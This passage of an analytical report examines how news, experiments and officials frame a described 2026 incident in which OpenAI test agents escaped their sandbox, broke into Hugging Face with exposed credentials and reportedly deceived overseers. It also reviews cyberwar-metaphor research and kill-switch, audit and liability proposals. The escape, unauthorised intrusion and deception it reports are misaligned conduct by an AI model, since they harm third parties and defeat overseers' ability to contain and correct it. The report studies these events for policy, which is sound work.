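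In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either risk or progress. They then discussed an unrelated subject, brain–computer interfaces, with either "Kai", a chatbot with a human avatar and a warm manner, or "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a drier style. The article had no significant direct effect on any of the five ratings of the chatbot. Silva Luna and colleagues found an indirect effect, in which the progress article reduced fear and lower fear went with more trust, but it amounted to only 0.05 points. Alarming news about AI evidently did little to change how people judged the chatbot they were using. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai than with InfoBot, by 0.54 points, but did not trust Kai more overall.

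### Making the people behind AI visible

None of these experiments tested whether readers notice the people who build and run an AI system. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested this in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which draws on data from 8,255 Americans. Most of them took part in survey experiments in 2022 and 2023. Participants in those experiments read a short message about AI or, in the comparison groups, nothing.

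According to the FrameWorks Institute, the public sees AI as opposed to humanity and therefore overlooks the people who design it and put it to use. Two messages it tested listed these people, from those who choose the training data to those who interpret the results. The messages reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4 and 6.2 percent, though only one of these effects was clearly significant. These reductions are modest, given that the messages had explained at length that AI depends on people, the same point the survey asked about.

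These tests used metaphors about bias, not escape. Describing AI as an "echo" of society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.8 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The increase was 6.5 percent when the message added that powerful people control AI, so the claim about power seems to have mattered more than the metaphor. A message that AI "amplifies" bias reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by 4.0 percent, but it also explained how biased data lead to biased results, and the comparison group read nothing. The surveys also asked about policies, but the survey results the institute published to support its advice are all about beliefs.

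In interviews and focus groups, people who feared an AI takeover seemed reassured when they read that AI isn't conscious. The institute counts this as progress because it wants people to see AI as something humans can control. But a lack of consciousness doesn't mean that humans can control AI. When OpenAI's agents took over a package service in July 2026, whether they were conscious had no bearing on whether OpenAI could stop them.

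### The Hugging Face story in focus groups

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, used the Hugging Face intrusion itself in dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen to a message. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The groups were made up of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

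In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model "escaping its 'sandbox,' hacking others, and engaging in deception". Most participants hadn't heard of the intrusion, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and made future dangers seem plausible.

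Participants also mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Few of Cheng and colleagues' participants had described AI as a menace, but the escape story apparently reminded people of films they knew. The new script may have encouraged this, because it included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction.

This is useful evidence about how a campaign might tell the story, but weak evidence about the effect of the word "escape". The second script replaced warnings from company leaders with a real event, and Engagious also rewrote other arguments between the rounds. A plain account of the same event might have worked just as well. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, so outsiders can't judge how large or reliable the change was.

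The story may also have made little difference to what people wanted governments to do. In the first round, before Engagious added the story, participants already supported all six proposed policies, including compulsory incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June, found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The survey took place a month before the intrusion, so the escape story did not create this demand.

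### Alarming facts and escape wording

Escape stories differ from routine AI news in both facts and words. Let Y(c, w) be readers' average level of concern, where c = 1 if the report contains alarming facts and w = 1 if it uses escape wording. The difference between an escape story and a plain, unalarming report is then

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)].

The first bracket is the effect of alarming facts stated in plain language. The second is the added effect of escape wording, which is what worries critics of phrases such as "went rogue".

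The experiments on AI mostly provide evidence about the effects of claims, not metaphors. Bingaman and colleagues called one of their warnings "Pandora's box", which sounds like an escape metaphor, but this was only their label, and participants read a literal claim about danger. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines also differed in what they claimed about AI. Hou and colleagues changed opinions with an alarming "Doomsday" packet but found almost no effect when they varied wording alone. However, the wording they tested made AI sound human and did not suggest that it had escaped.

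There is good evidence that alarming content about AI makes people more worried, but hardly any on whether the word "escape" adds to the worry. A newspaper that replaced "escaped" with "gained internet access without permission" would still be reporting that AI agents had broken into another company, which many readers would probably find frightening in any wording.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have described the same AI incident to one group of people as an attack, to another as an escape and to a third as an accident. Two recent studies of blame covered a similar subject but did not use a similar design.

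*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes an experiment in which 50 participants all read the same description of an AI that hacks bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. They could not rate the developer. Later experiments in the study varied how much agency the AI had, which is a fact about the AI rather than a choice of words.

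In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault for harms involving generative AI among the user, the victim, and the AI system together with the company that deployed it. They all saw the same description of each case, so the study can't show whether a different description would change whom they blamed. It also can't show whether people blame the AI instead of the company, because it treated the two as one party.

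A direct test of how these words affect readers would be fairly easy to run. Participants would read about an AI agent that, during a company's test, found a software flaw, reached the internet and entered another firm's servers without being told to. Depending on the group, the text would call this an attack, an escape, an accident or an incident. Participants would then rate the AI and the company separately, say which policies they support, and describe what they think happened. Their descriptions would show whether "attack" had led them to imagine a human attacker.

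The main requirement is enough people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, researchers need roughly

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each. If the wording had the average effect that Brugman and colleagues found for metaphors, d = 0.11, this would mean about 1,300 people per group, or 5,200 for all four. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their third experiment alone, so such a study is within reach.

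## What cyberwar language did to cybersecurity policy

Americans have compared computer intrusions to acts of war since the early 1990s. Cybersecurity therefore lets scholars study what happens when officials use war language for decades and build institutions around it, which a survey experiment lasting a few minutes can't show. They have looked for the effects in military doctrine, international negotiations and public demands for retaliation.

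### Twenty-five years of "cyber Pearl Harbor"

The phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" compares a sudden, crippling attack on the United States through its computer networks to Japan's surprise attack in 1941, which brought the country into the Second World War. Lawson and Middleton, in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced the phrase from its first appearance in 1991 to the eve of Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. Its meaning hardly changed in that time, referring to physical catastrophe after an attack on critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. Government officials did the most to spread the warning, often with little evidence and without making clear who might attack, and news media repeated it uncritically.

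The best-known of these officials is Leon Panetta, who warned as defence secretary in 2012 of an attack that would "cause physical destruction and the loss of life" (Lawson and Valeriano, *The Russian ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ That Wasn’t*, 2020). Sceptics had objected long before. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, an early rebuttal in Issues in Science and Technology, described the government's evidence as "shaky at best".

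Russia's operations in 2016 caused no blackouts or explosions. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Middleton argued that constant worry about doomsday had left the country looking for the wrong threat. They quoted James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said that by concentrating on infrastructure the United States had "created a cyber Maginot Line that our opponents easily move around". (The Maginot Line was the chain of French forts that the German army bypassed in 1940.)

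The phrase certainly described something other than what Russia did, but it is harder to show that it caused anyone to miss the Russian operations. Months before they took place in 2016, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat, so the country's most senior intelligence official was not misled by the metaphor. Lawson and Middleton rely here on the judgement of experts looking back, and they accept that infrastructure needs protection. Russian hackers have got into American power plants, and if the warnings persuaded power companies to improve their defences, they may have helped prevent the predicted disaster.

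People kept using the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" after the event that should have discredited it. Panetta repeated his warning in 2019, and by December 2020 some people believed that a cyber Pearl Harbor had happened twice in two months. In a 2021 Gallup study cited by Shandler (2023), Americans ranked "cyberterrorism" as the most critical threat to their country, ahead of Russian aggression and the spread of COVID, though nobody knows how much of that fear came from the metaphor.

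### From a "domain" to a military command

Anyone who hears "cyber Pearl Harbor" can tell that it is a comparison and can reject it. In *What's in a Name?*, Branch (2020) studied comparisons that are harder to notice because they are built into a thing's ordinary name, and called them foundational metaphors. Branch's example is "cyberspace domain", the US military's name for the internet and related systems.

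In the 1990s the US military mostly wrote about "information warfare", a broad term covering everything from propaganda to destroying the enemy's equipment. "Cyberspace" came from the novelist William Gibson, who later called the word "evocative and essentially meaningless". In 2004 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed cyberspace as a domain alongside air, land, sea and space, and the Pentagon officially adopted that definition in 2008.

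The new label made it easier to argue for a military role. Civilians use the land, sea and air, but few people object when the armed forces operate there too. This comparison weakened the objection from Department of Homeland Security officials that cyberspace was "fundamentally a civilian space". The officials tried calling it an "ecosystem" instead, but they could not avoid the word "cyberspace".

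The military then had to decide which part of it should take on this role. The Air Force wanted it and described its mission as "to fly and fight in the Air, Space, and Cyberspace". But if cyberspace is a separate domain, it makes little sense to give it to a service that already has one. In 2008 the Pentagon refused to make the Air Force's cyber command permanent. A year later it created US Cyber Command, which combined military cyber tasks in one organisation.

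Cyber Command changed what the United States did. Spies who break into a network usually avoid disrupting it, because that would reveal their methods. The command works closely with the National Security Agency, a spy agency, but has its own authority to fight. In 2018 it adopted a strategy of "defending forward", which means acting inside other countries' networks before an attack arrives. On the day of that year's congressional elections, it reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian organisation suspected of election interference. The head of the command, Paul Nakasone, later defended the strategy by saying that "our naval forces do not defend by staying in port", an argument that depends on already thinking of the internet as a kind of sea.

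Branch compares the Pentagon with the Department of Homeland Security, which talked about "critical infrastructure" rather than a domain. After Russia's interference in 2016, Homeland Security concentrated on protecting election systems and reorganised its staff into a new agency, CISA, while the Pentagon targeted the Russians. This fits the theory, but the two departments have different jobs, and Homeland Security would probably not have raided Russian networks whatever language it used.

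Branch claims only that the language made some arguments easier to win. Other causes include the growing skill of foreign hackers, the militarisation of American policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the way the Pentagon pays for new tasks. The documents show that officials used the metaphor at each stage, even in secret memos, so it was more than public relations. They can't show that the Pentagon would have decided differently without the word "domain".

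### War, public health and ecosystems

The philosopher Donald Schön introduced the idea of a generative metaphor in 1979 with a story about engineers trying to improve a synthetic paintbrush that left uneven strokes. One of them remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump. They began to look at the spaces between the bristles, through which the paint flows, and designed a better brush. Schön thought metaphors work the same way in politics, where people have to decide what the problem is before they can solve it.

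Julia Slupska, a researcher on cybersecurity policy, applied this idea to the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including some in hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. But the hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows that the National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret. Another group had stolen it from the agency. Microsoft had released a patch, but many organisations had not installed it. The metaphor used affects which of these parties seems responsible.

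| Metaphor | The problem | Who should act | Policy it suggests | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | A hostile state | Governments and armed forces | Identify and punish the attacker; apply the laws of war | Insecure software and missing repairs |
| Public health | Conditions that let infections spread | Network operators, companies and users | Count vulnerable machines, repair them and isolate infected ones | The people who write malicious software |
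| Ecosystem | Damage to an environment that everyone shares | Anyone whose systems put others at risk | National targets for reducing the damage | Governments that benefit from the damage |

CyberGreen, a non-profit, already takes the public health approach. It scans the internet for servers that attackers could misuse and publishes the results to pressure the countries responsible. It likens usual cybersecurity practice to treating malaria while leaving the mosquito swamp alone. Based on the ecosystem metaphor, Slupska suggests an agreement like the Paris climate accord, in which governments set their own targets. They might promise to report a set number of software flaws to the manufacturers instead of saving them for spying. Outsiders could check such a promise more easily than a ban on hoarding flaws, because a manufacturer can confirm that it received a report.

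Slupska blames the war metaphor for narrowing international negotiations. The longest-running UN talks on cybersecurity broke down when Russia, China and Cuba refused to confirm that the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply online. Cuba's representative said this would legitimise military action. Earlier rounds had succeeded in 2013 and 2015 with reports about "information and communication technologies", and Branch thinks this neutral wording may have helped. But the governments also disagreed about how far a state may control what its citizens read, and changing the metaphor would not have settled that dispute.

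Replacing war metaphors with disease metaphors creates other problems. Betz and Stevens (2013), in *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*, warn that talk of viruses can conceal the fact that people write them, often for political reasons. Advice about "cyber hygiene" can also make victims seem careless. Betz and Stevens still think war language does more harm, because it encourages groupthink and suggests that one side must lose for the other to win. They also quote the security analyst Martin Libicki's remark that "there is no forced entry in cyberspace", since an intruder can use only the paths that a system permits. His remark is a useful correction to the idea that intruders break in by force, and it fits the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents used login credentials that somebody had left exposed.

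### Whether "cyberwar" is war

Thomas Rid, a scholar of war, made the best-known objection to the term "cyberwar" in a 2012 article titled "Cyber War Will Not Take Place". Rid argued that an act of war must be potentially lethal, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. No cyberattack up to then had met all three conditions. Rid preferred older words for what states do online: sabotage, espionage and subversion.

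The main replies concern attacks that have not happened yet. Watcharaporn (2026), in *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar*, discusses John Stone and Herbert Lin's argument that code can be as violent as a bomb if, for example, it opens the floodgates of a dam. Watcharaporn tries to settle the dispute by proposing that an operation resembles war only if it is destructive and the victim can tell who was responsible and what they wanted. Watcharaporn finds no operation that meets both conditions. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was destructive, but its makers kept their role deniable. The flood of traffic that overwhelmed Estonian websites in 2007 had a fairly clear political message but did only temporary harm.

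The distinction mattered for Estonia, a NATO member, which might have asked its allies to defend it by force if it had called the flood of traffic an armed attack. Lawson (2012), in *Putting the War in Cyberwar*, explains how people come to describe such incidents as war. They use the word for protest, crime and spying because all of these involve the same tools. They then find that the laws of war don't fit, and some conclude that the laws are out of date. Following this reasoning, a NATO research centre suggested that an "attack" need not involve death, injury or destruction. Lawson would judge an incident by its effects rather than its tools, and by that standard most of what people call cyberwar is not war.

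At a 2011 conference, the security expert Bruce Schneier made a more political argument, which Badger (2011) reported in *Metaphors matter in "cyber war" debate*: "Things you'd never agree to in peacetime, you agree to in wartime." Americans were then debating whether the president should have a "kill switch" for the internet, and Schneier thought the answer depended largely on whether they believed the country was at war. He added that companies selling defences had a financial interest in the metaphor.

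Badger's examples of wartime sacrifices, such as the internment of Japanese Americans, come from a real war, and a metaphorical war may persuade people much less. The experiments described earlier found that war metaphors had small and inconsistent effects on policy preferences. People also don't need war language to want a kill switch, since most American voters already wanted one for powerful AI before the Hugging Face intrusion. Schneier's point about money is stronger, because a company can profit from a metaphor even if it persuades only the officials who sign contracts.

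### When the public wants to hit back

Kreps and Das's *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity* reports that Americans were far more willing to support airstrikes in response to a cyberattack that killed Americans than to one that did economic damage. Agreement between the two political parties on who was responsible had a smaller effect, but it increased support for a wider range of retaliatory responses. In *Americans are united on retaliating against Russian cyberattacks*, Kreps and Das suggest that people see such agreement as so rare that the evidence must be good.

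In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed realistic television news reports to 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. In some reports, terrorists derailed a train and killed seven passengers. In others, they stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Each crime was presented to one group as a cyberattack by an unidentified perpetrator and to another as a conventional attack. A fifth group saw no report. All participants rated their support for missile strikes and cyber strikes against the attacker from 1 to 6.

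Support was lowest after the cyber theft, about 0.4 points lower than after the conventional attack on the train. When the cyberattack killed people, support was as high as after a conventional attack. These differences came mainly from Britain and Israel, and the American participants showed none. Shandler and colleagues also found that angrier people wanted more retaliation, and that anger explained the link between the attacks and support for retaliation better than anxiety did. Because they did not assign anger at random, this evidence is weaker.

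Participants who saw no report knew only that the questions concerned an attack on their country, yet they supported retaliation as strongly as those who had watched a report of a deadly attack. In a follow-up with 737 people, Shandler and colleagues found that participants who saw no report had imagined an attack with many casualties. The word "attack" alone apparently made people think of the worst kind. A headline that an AI "attacked" a company might do the same, although it would at least name a victim.

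Public support for retaliation also depends on how certain intelligence agencies are about who the attacker was. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios. For example, agencies might be 70 percent certain that China was responsible in one scenario and 40 percent certain that the United Kingdom was responsible in the other. Support fell as certainty fell, but it fell less when the suspect was a rival than when it was an ally. At 50 percent certainty, people were more inclined to retaliate against China than against the United Kingdom. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), the public needed about 60 percent certainty on average before it would support an economic, diplomatic or military response.

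That is not a high standard. If the agencies' estimates are accurate, a government that retaliates at 60 percent certainty will punish the wrong country four times out of ten. Waiting has a cost as well. Let p be the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker, and R the damage it would then do in return. A state planning an attack expects a penalty of

p × R,

so it has less to fear when attribution is poor. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* points out that a victim may not even know whether an attack has occurred. A government that demands more certainty makes fewer mistakes but lets more attackers go unpunished.

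Researchers disagree about how much the damage from a cyberattack affects support for retaliation. *Responding to uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) found strong support whatever the scale of the attack, which conflicts with Kreps and Das's result. It found that the certainty and timing of attribution mattered most. There is therefore stronger evidence for the effect of certainty than for the effect of casualties.

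Politicians have made the mistake one would expect from these experiments. In July 2009, after a flood of traffic hit American and South Korean websites, the Republican congressman Peter Hoekstra wanted the US military to answer North Korea with a "show of force". Lawson recounts that the attack later turned out not to have come from North Korea. Sometimes there is no attacker. Shandler told Georgia Tech that a supposed cyberattack on a Florida water plant was actually an employee's mistake.

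### When "attack" is the literal word

The hostility behind some cyber incidents was real, though critics of cyberwar language sometimes write as if it were imaginary. Israel blinded Syrian radar before an air raid in 2007, North Korean hackers broke into Sony Pictures in 2014 over a film that mocked their leader, and Russian spies tampered with software updates to get into American government agencies. "Attack" or "espionage" was a literal description of these acts.

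Incidents that involve AI agents can be hostile too. JadePuffer, which came to light in July 2026, was a ransomware operation, meaning one that locks up a victim's data and demands money. Banning the word "attack" from reports about AI would make it hard to describe JadePuffer accurately. Even when an attack is literal, the best response may be the one the public health metaphor suggests. The hackers behind WannaCry meant harm, but many of their victims could have protected themselves by installing Microsoft's patch.

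The worst fears about war language have not come true either. Lawson quoted the scholar Myriam Dunn Cavelty's warning that careless use of the metaphor leads "eventually" to real war. People have talked of cyberwar for more than thirty years, yet studies that Watcharaporn reviews find that states have mostly kept their online conflicts limited. War games even suggest that a cyber operation can give leaders a nonviolent way to respond. Some experts still think escalation is likely, but rhetoric has evidently not been enough to cause it so far.

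### AI incidents without an enemy

Deterrence is the part of cyberwar thinking that applies least well to an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion. It is supposed to change an enemy's plans through the threat of retaliation, but OpenAI's agents had no government behind them. Penalties could still make AI companies more careful, but courts and regulators can impose them without treating anyone as an enemy.

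Attribution still matters, but investigators need to ask whose agents were involved, what instructions they had, and whether anyone intended the result, rather than which hostile country was responsible. The operator's own records can answer much of this, an advantage investigators lack when looking for a foreign spy. But the operator may also have the most to lose from the answers.

Until the source of an intrusion is known, the danger of blaming a familiar enemy is at least as great as it was in 2009. Jardine and colleagues told their participants that somebody had attacked the country and asked only how to respond. After an intrusion by AI agents, it may not be true that anybody attacked the country. For five days in July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents had entered Hugging Face. If an official had suggested China during that time, many Americans would probably have found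 that easier to believe than the truth, which was that OpenAI had been running a test.

Attack language is still useful for the victim. Hugging Face had to shut the agents out and find out what they had taken, whether or not anyone meant harm. But the language becomes a problem when people use it to decide how to prevent the next intrusion, because better defences at Hugging Face would not have fixed OpenAI's sandbox.

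Branch's history suggests that official labels deserve more attention than headlines, because a term in an agency's mandate can determine for years who handles a problem. If governments classify every intrusion by an AI agent as a "cyberattack", they may assign the response to organisations that are good at finding foreign enemies but have little authority over an AI company's tests.

The "cyber Pearl Harbor" story is a less reliable guide to AI incidents. It suggests that people watching for a spectacular AI escape may overlook exposed passwords and ignored alerts, but it doesn't show that warnings about AI catastrophe are exaggerated. Russia's 2016 operations looked nothing like the disaster officials had described, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion was a small version of something AI safety researchers had been warning about.

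## How the competing accounts entered bills, investigations and lawsuits

American officials responded to the Hugging Face intrusion with a bill, several letters from Congress, a federal investigation, state inquiries and a lawsuit. Few of them kept to one frame, and many described the incident as an escape to explain why it was alarming but treated it as an operator's failure when deciding whom to pursue.

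### A kill switch bill that predates the news

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) announced the AI Kill Switch Act. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office wrote that OpenAI's model "went rogue, escaped its testing sandbox" and hacked Hugging Face. Lieu added that powerful AI systems "can go rogue" and that the government needs clear authority to shut them down.

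The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. These companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days and be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down entirely. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order any of these steps. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

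Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the intrusion, but the bill might not have covered it. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. The intrusion may not count as red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment, because Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". The bill also probably would not cover the internal research model that did most of the damage, because that model had no customers.

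The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face shut the agents out and three days before it told the public, so the drafters can't have been responding to headlines about an escape. The headlines later helped Lieu and Moran promote the bill.

PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the bill as H.R. 9917 and in committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members take their seats.

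### Letters from Congress

In early September the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. He called its leaders' decisions "reckless" and demanded internal messages and technical records by 1 October. He also wrote of "AI models going rogue" and asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (question quoted in CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He was describing the AI as a rebel while still looking for a person to hold responsible.

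The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal used even stronger language in a letter of 9 September, referring repeatedly to a "rogue operation" by agents that feared being caught (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). But he wanted "mandatory independent auditing", which a bill he had introduced with Hawley in 2025 would require, and his questions were mostly about the company. He asked whether OpenAI had restricted the outside investigation, why it released its next model when that model was harder to monitor, and when the board's safety committee learned of the breaches.

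House members were similarly divided in their wording. In *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats described models that "escaped a testing environment". Rep. Casar's office instead asked in a letter about "potential negligence on the part of OpenAI". After OpenAI replied on 31 August, the office called the answer insufficient and said it revealed improper sandboxing.

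### Consumer protection and "data breach"

State attorneys general acted before the Senate. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed an experimental artificial intelligence model". The verb suggests a dangerous animal, but it also makes OpenAI responsible for releasing it. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, protect whistleblowers and stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. They relied on early news reports and repeated the mistaken claim that the agents wanted to steal an answer key.

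Alabama followed with a subpoena. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General called the event a "data breach", an "AI lab leak" and an example of "rogue AI" on a single page. Montana's attorney general also announced an investigation into a "data breach", while Pennsylvania's used the term "security breach".

"Data breach" is an odd description of what OpenAI did, because people usually ask after a breach whether the company that held the data protected it properly, and here that company was Hugging Face, the victim. The term probably appeals to state attorneys general because they already enforce laws on privacy and deceptive business practices but have no comparable law on AI agents that break into other companies. The subpoena is for evidence that OpenAI broke Alabama's privacy and deceptive-practices laws.

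The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar reason to treat the matter as consumer protection. The Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC asked for records of security incidents and also for marketing materials and privacy policies, because its case would depend on whether the companies had treated consumers unfairly or misled them. It also plans to make executives testify.

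### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and rejected the escape story. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the intrusion "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Some headlines about the lawsuit still used "rogue", with quotation marks in CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) and without them in Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

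One of the suit's two main claims is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. The other is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by running unsafe tests and misleading people about its precautions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public.

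California wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, about as much as the Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty would reach in half an hour. A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. The orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

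| Response | Main frame | What officials want | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Escape | Shutdown powers and incident reports | In a House committee |
| Hawley's Senate inquiry | Escape and operator failure | Internal messages and technical records | Answers were due on 1 October |
| FTC investigation | Operator failure | Documents and executives' testimony | Demands sent on 14 October |
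| Letter from 15 states | Escape, with the company at fault | Preserved records and a halt to tests | Sent on 3 August |
| Alabama's investigation | Data breach and escape | Documents from OpenAI | Subpoena announced on 24 August |
| California's lawsuit | Operator failure | Court orders, penalties and profits | Filed on 16 November |

None of these officials used the accident frame in the sense that nobody was at fault.

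### Klonick's argument about remedies

Klonick argued that the escape frame "systematically selects for the wrong regulatory responses". In her view, a kill switch solves the problem OpenAI had described, a machine that is too powerful, but does nothing about a company that turns off its own safeguards, contains its tests badly and harms a third party without outside oversight or clear liability. She would require companies to report incidents, let independent auditors examine their tests, meet security standards for internal testing and pay for harm to others.

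Klonick also warned that the first remedy chosen would be hard to undo. Her example is the website cookie notice, which remains even though few people think it works. She doubted that the government needed a new kill switch, because in June it had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models.

The text of the Kill Switch Act supports Klonick's argument more strongly than she claimed. She pointed out that most AI rules don't cover models that companies use internally, and the bill doesn't either. It provides for an audit only after an emergency order, to check that the company obeyed. It also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might never see an incident report.

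Her claim that the escape frame selects the remedy is weaker, because people who used that frame asked for different things. Blumenthal wrote about rogue agents and asked for audits. The 15 attorneys general wrote that the agent "escaped" and asked for records. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, by a writer worried about dangerous AI inside companies, recommends external auditors, mandatory logging and incident reports, nearly the same list as Klonick's. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank IAPS, calls the intrusion a "clear warning shot" and recommends that governments oversee AI that companies use internally. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, whose title is an escape metaphor, concludes that "attempts at control are futile" and that governments should invest in defence.

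Courts have also long connected escape with liability. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, in the 1860s, English judges made a mill owner pay after water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. They reasoned that anyone who keeps something likely to do mischief if it escapes does so at their own risk. Many American courts apply a similar rule to people who keep wild animals. Someone who thinks of an AI agent as an escaped animal may want stronger containment, but will probably also want whoever was keeping it to pay for the damage.

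### The case for shutdown powers

A shutdown power could be useful whatever caused an incident, because somebody has to stop the model whether it is pursuing a goal of its own or an engineer gave it the wrong permissions. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made this point in supporting the bill. He wanted companies to be able to shut down a system when it "malfunctions, causes serious harm, or slips out of human control", and only the last of these describes an escape.

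OpenAI's difficulties in July strengthen the case for giving companies a legal deadline to find and stop every copy of a dangerous model, and for having them practise doing so. OpenAI knew by 20 July that its agents were responsible. But Nguyen and colleagues report that it did not shut down the research models until 23 July, did not stop training and running them until 25 July, and found one last version still active on 29 July, nine days after it knew.

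The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) accepts that the agents had "gone rogue" but points out that they never copied themselves elsewhere. They kept running on OpenAI's computers, so a shutdown by OpenAI would at least have worked. If agents ever did copy their model to other people's machines, shutting down the developer's computers would no longer be enough.

But a faster shutdown would not have protected Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion itself a week before OpenAI identified the agents. The length of an incident is roughly

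T = t(notice) + t(decide) + t(stop),

the time it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the system. A shutdown requirement reduces the third term, and an emergency order might reduce the second. In July most of the damage happened during the first. Klonick's audits and security standards, along with better monitoring, are aimed at that term, so they would complement a kill switch rather than compete with it.

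A shutdown can also cause harm, for example if a hospital or power company depends on the model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and to consider milder steps such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version.

### "AI model hazards"

In a report from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, Nguyen and colleagues propose treating such incidents as "AI model hazards", which they define as "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards" for which companies can be held accountable. The word "hazard" is familiar from workplace safety. An inspector who finds an unguarded saw asks who removed the guard, who knew, and who let work continue, rather than why the saw cut somebody.

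Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators could help the company defend itself. This fear makes sense because courts generally hold a careless company responsible for harm it could have foreseen, and an inquiry into why a model behaved so strangely helps the company present the incident as new and unexpected. Nguyen and colleagues would start with the company's decisions, such as resuming the tests on 7 July.

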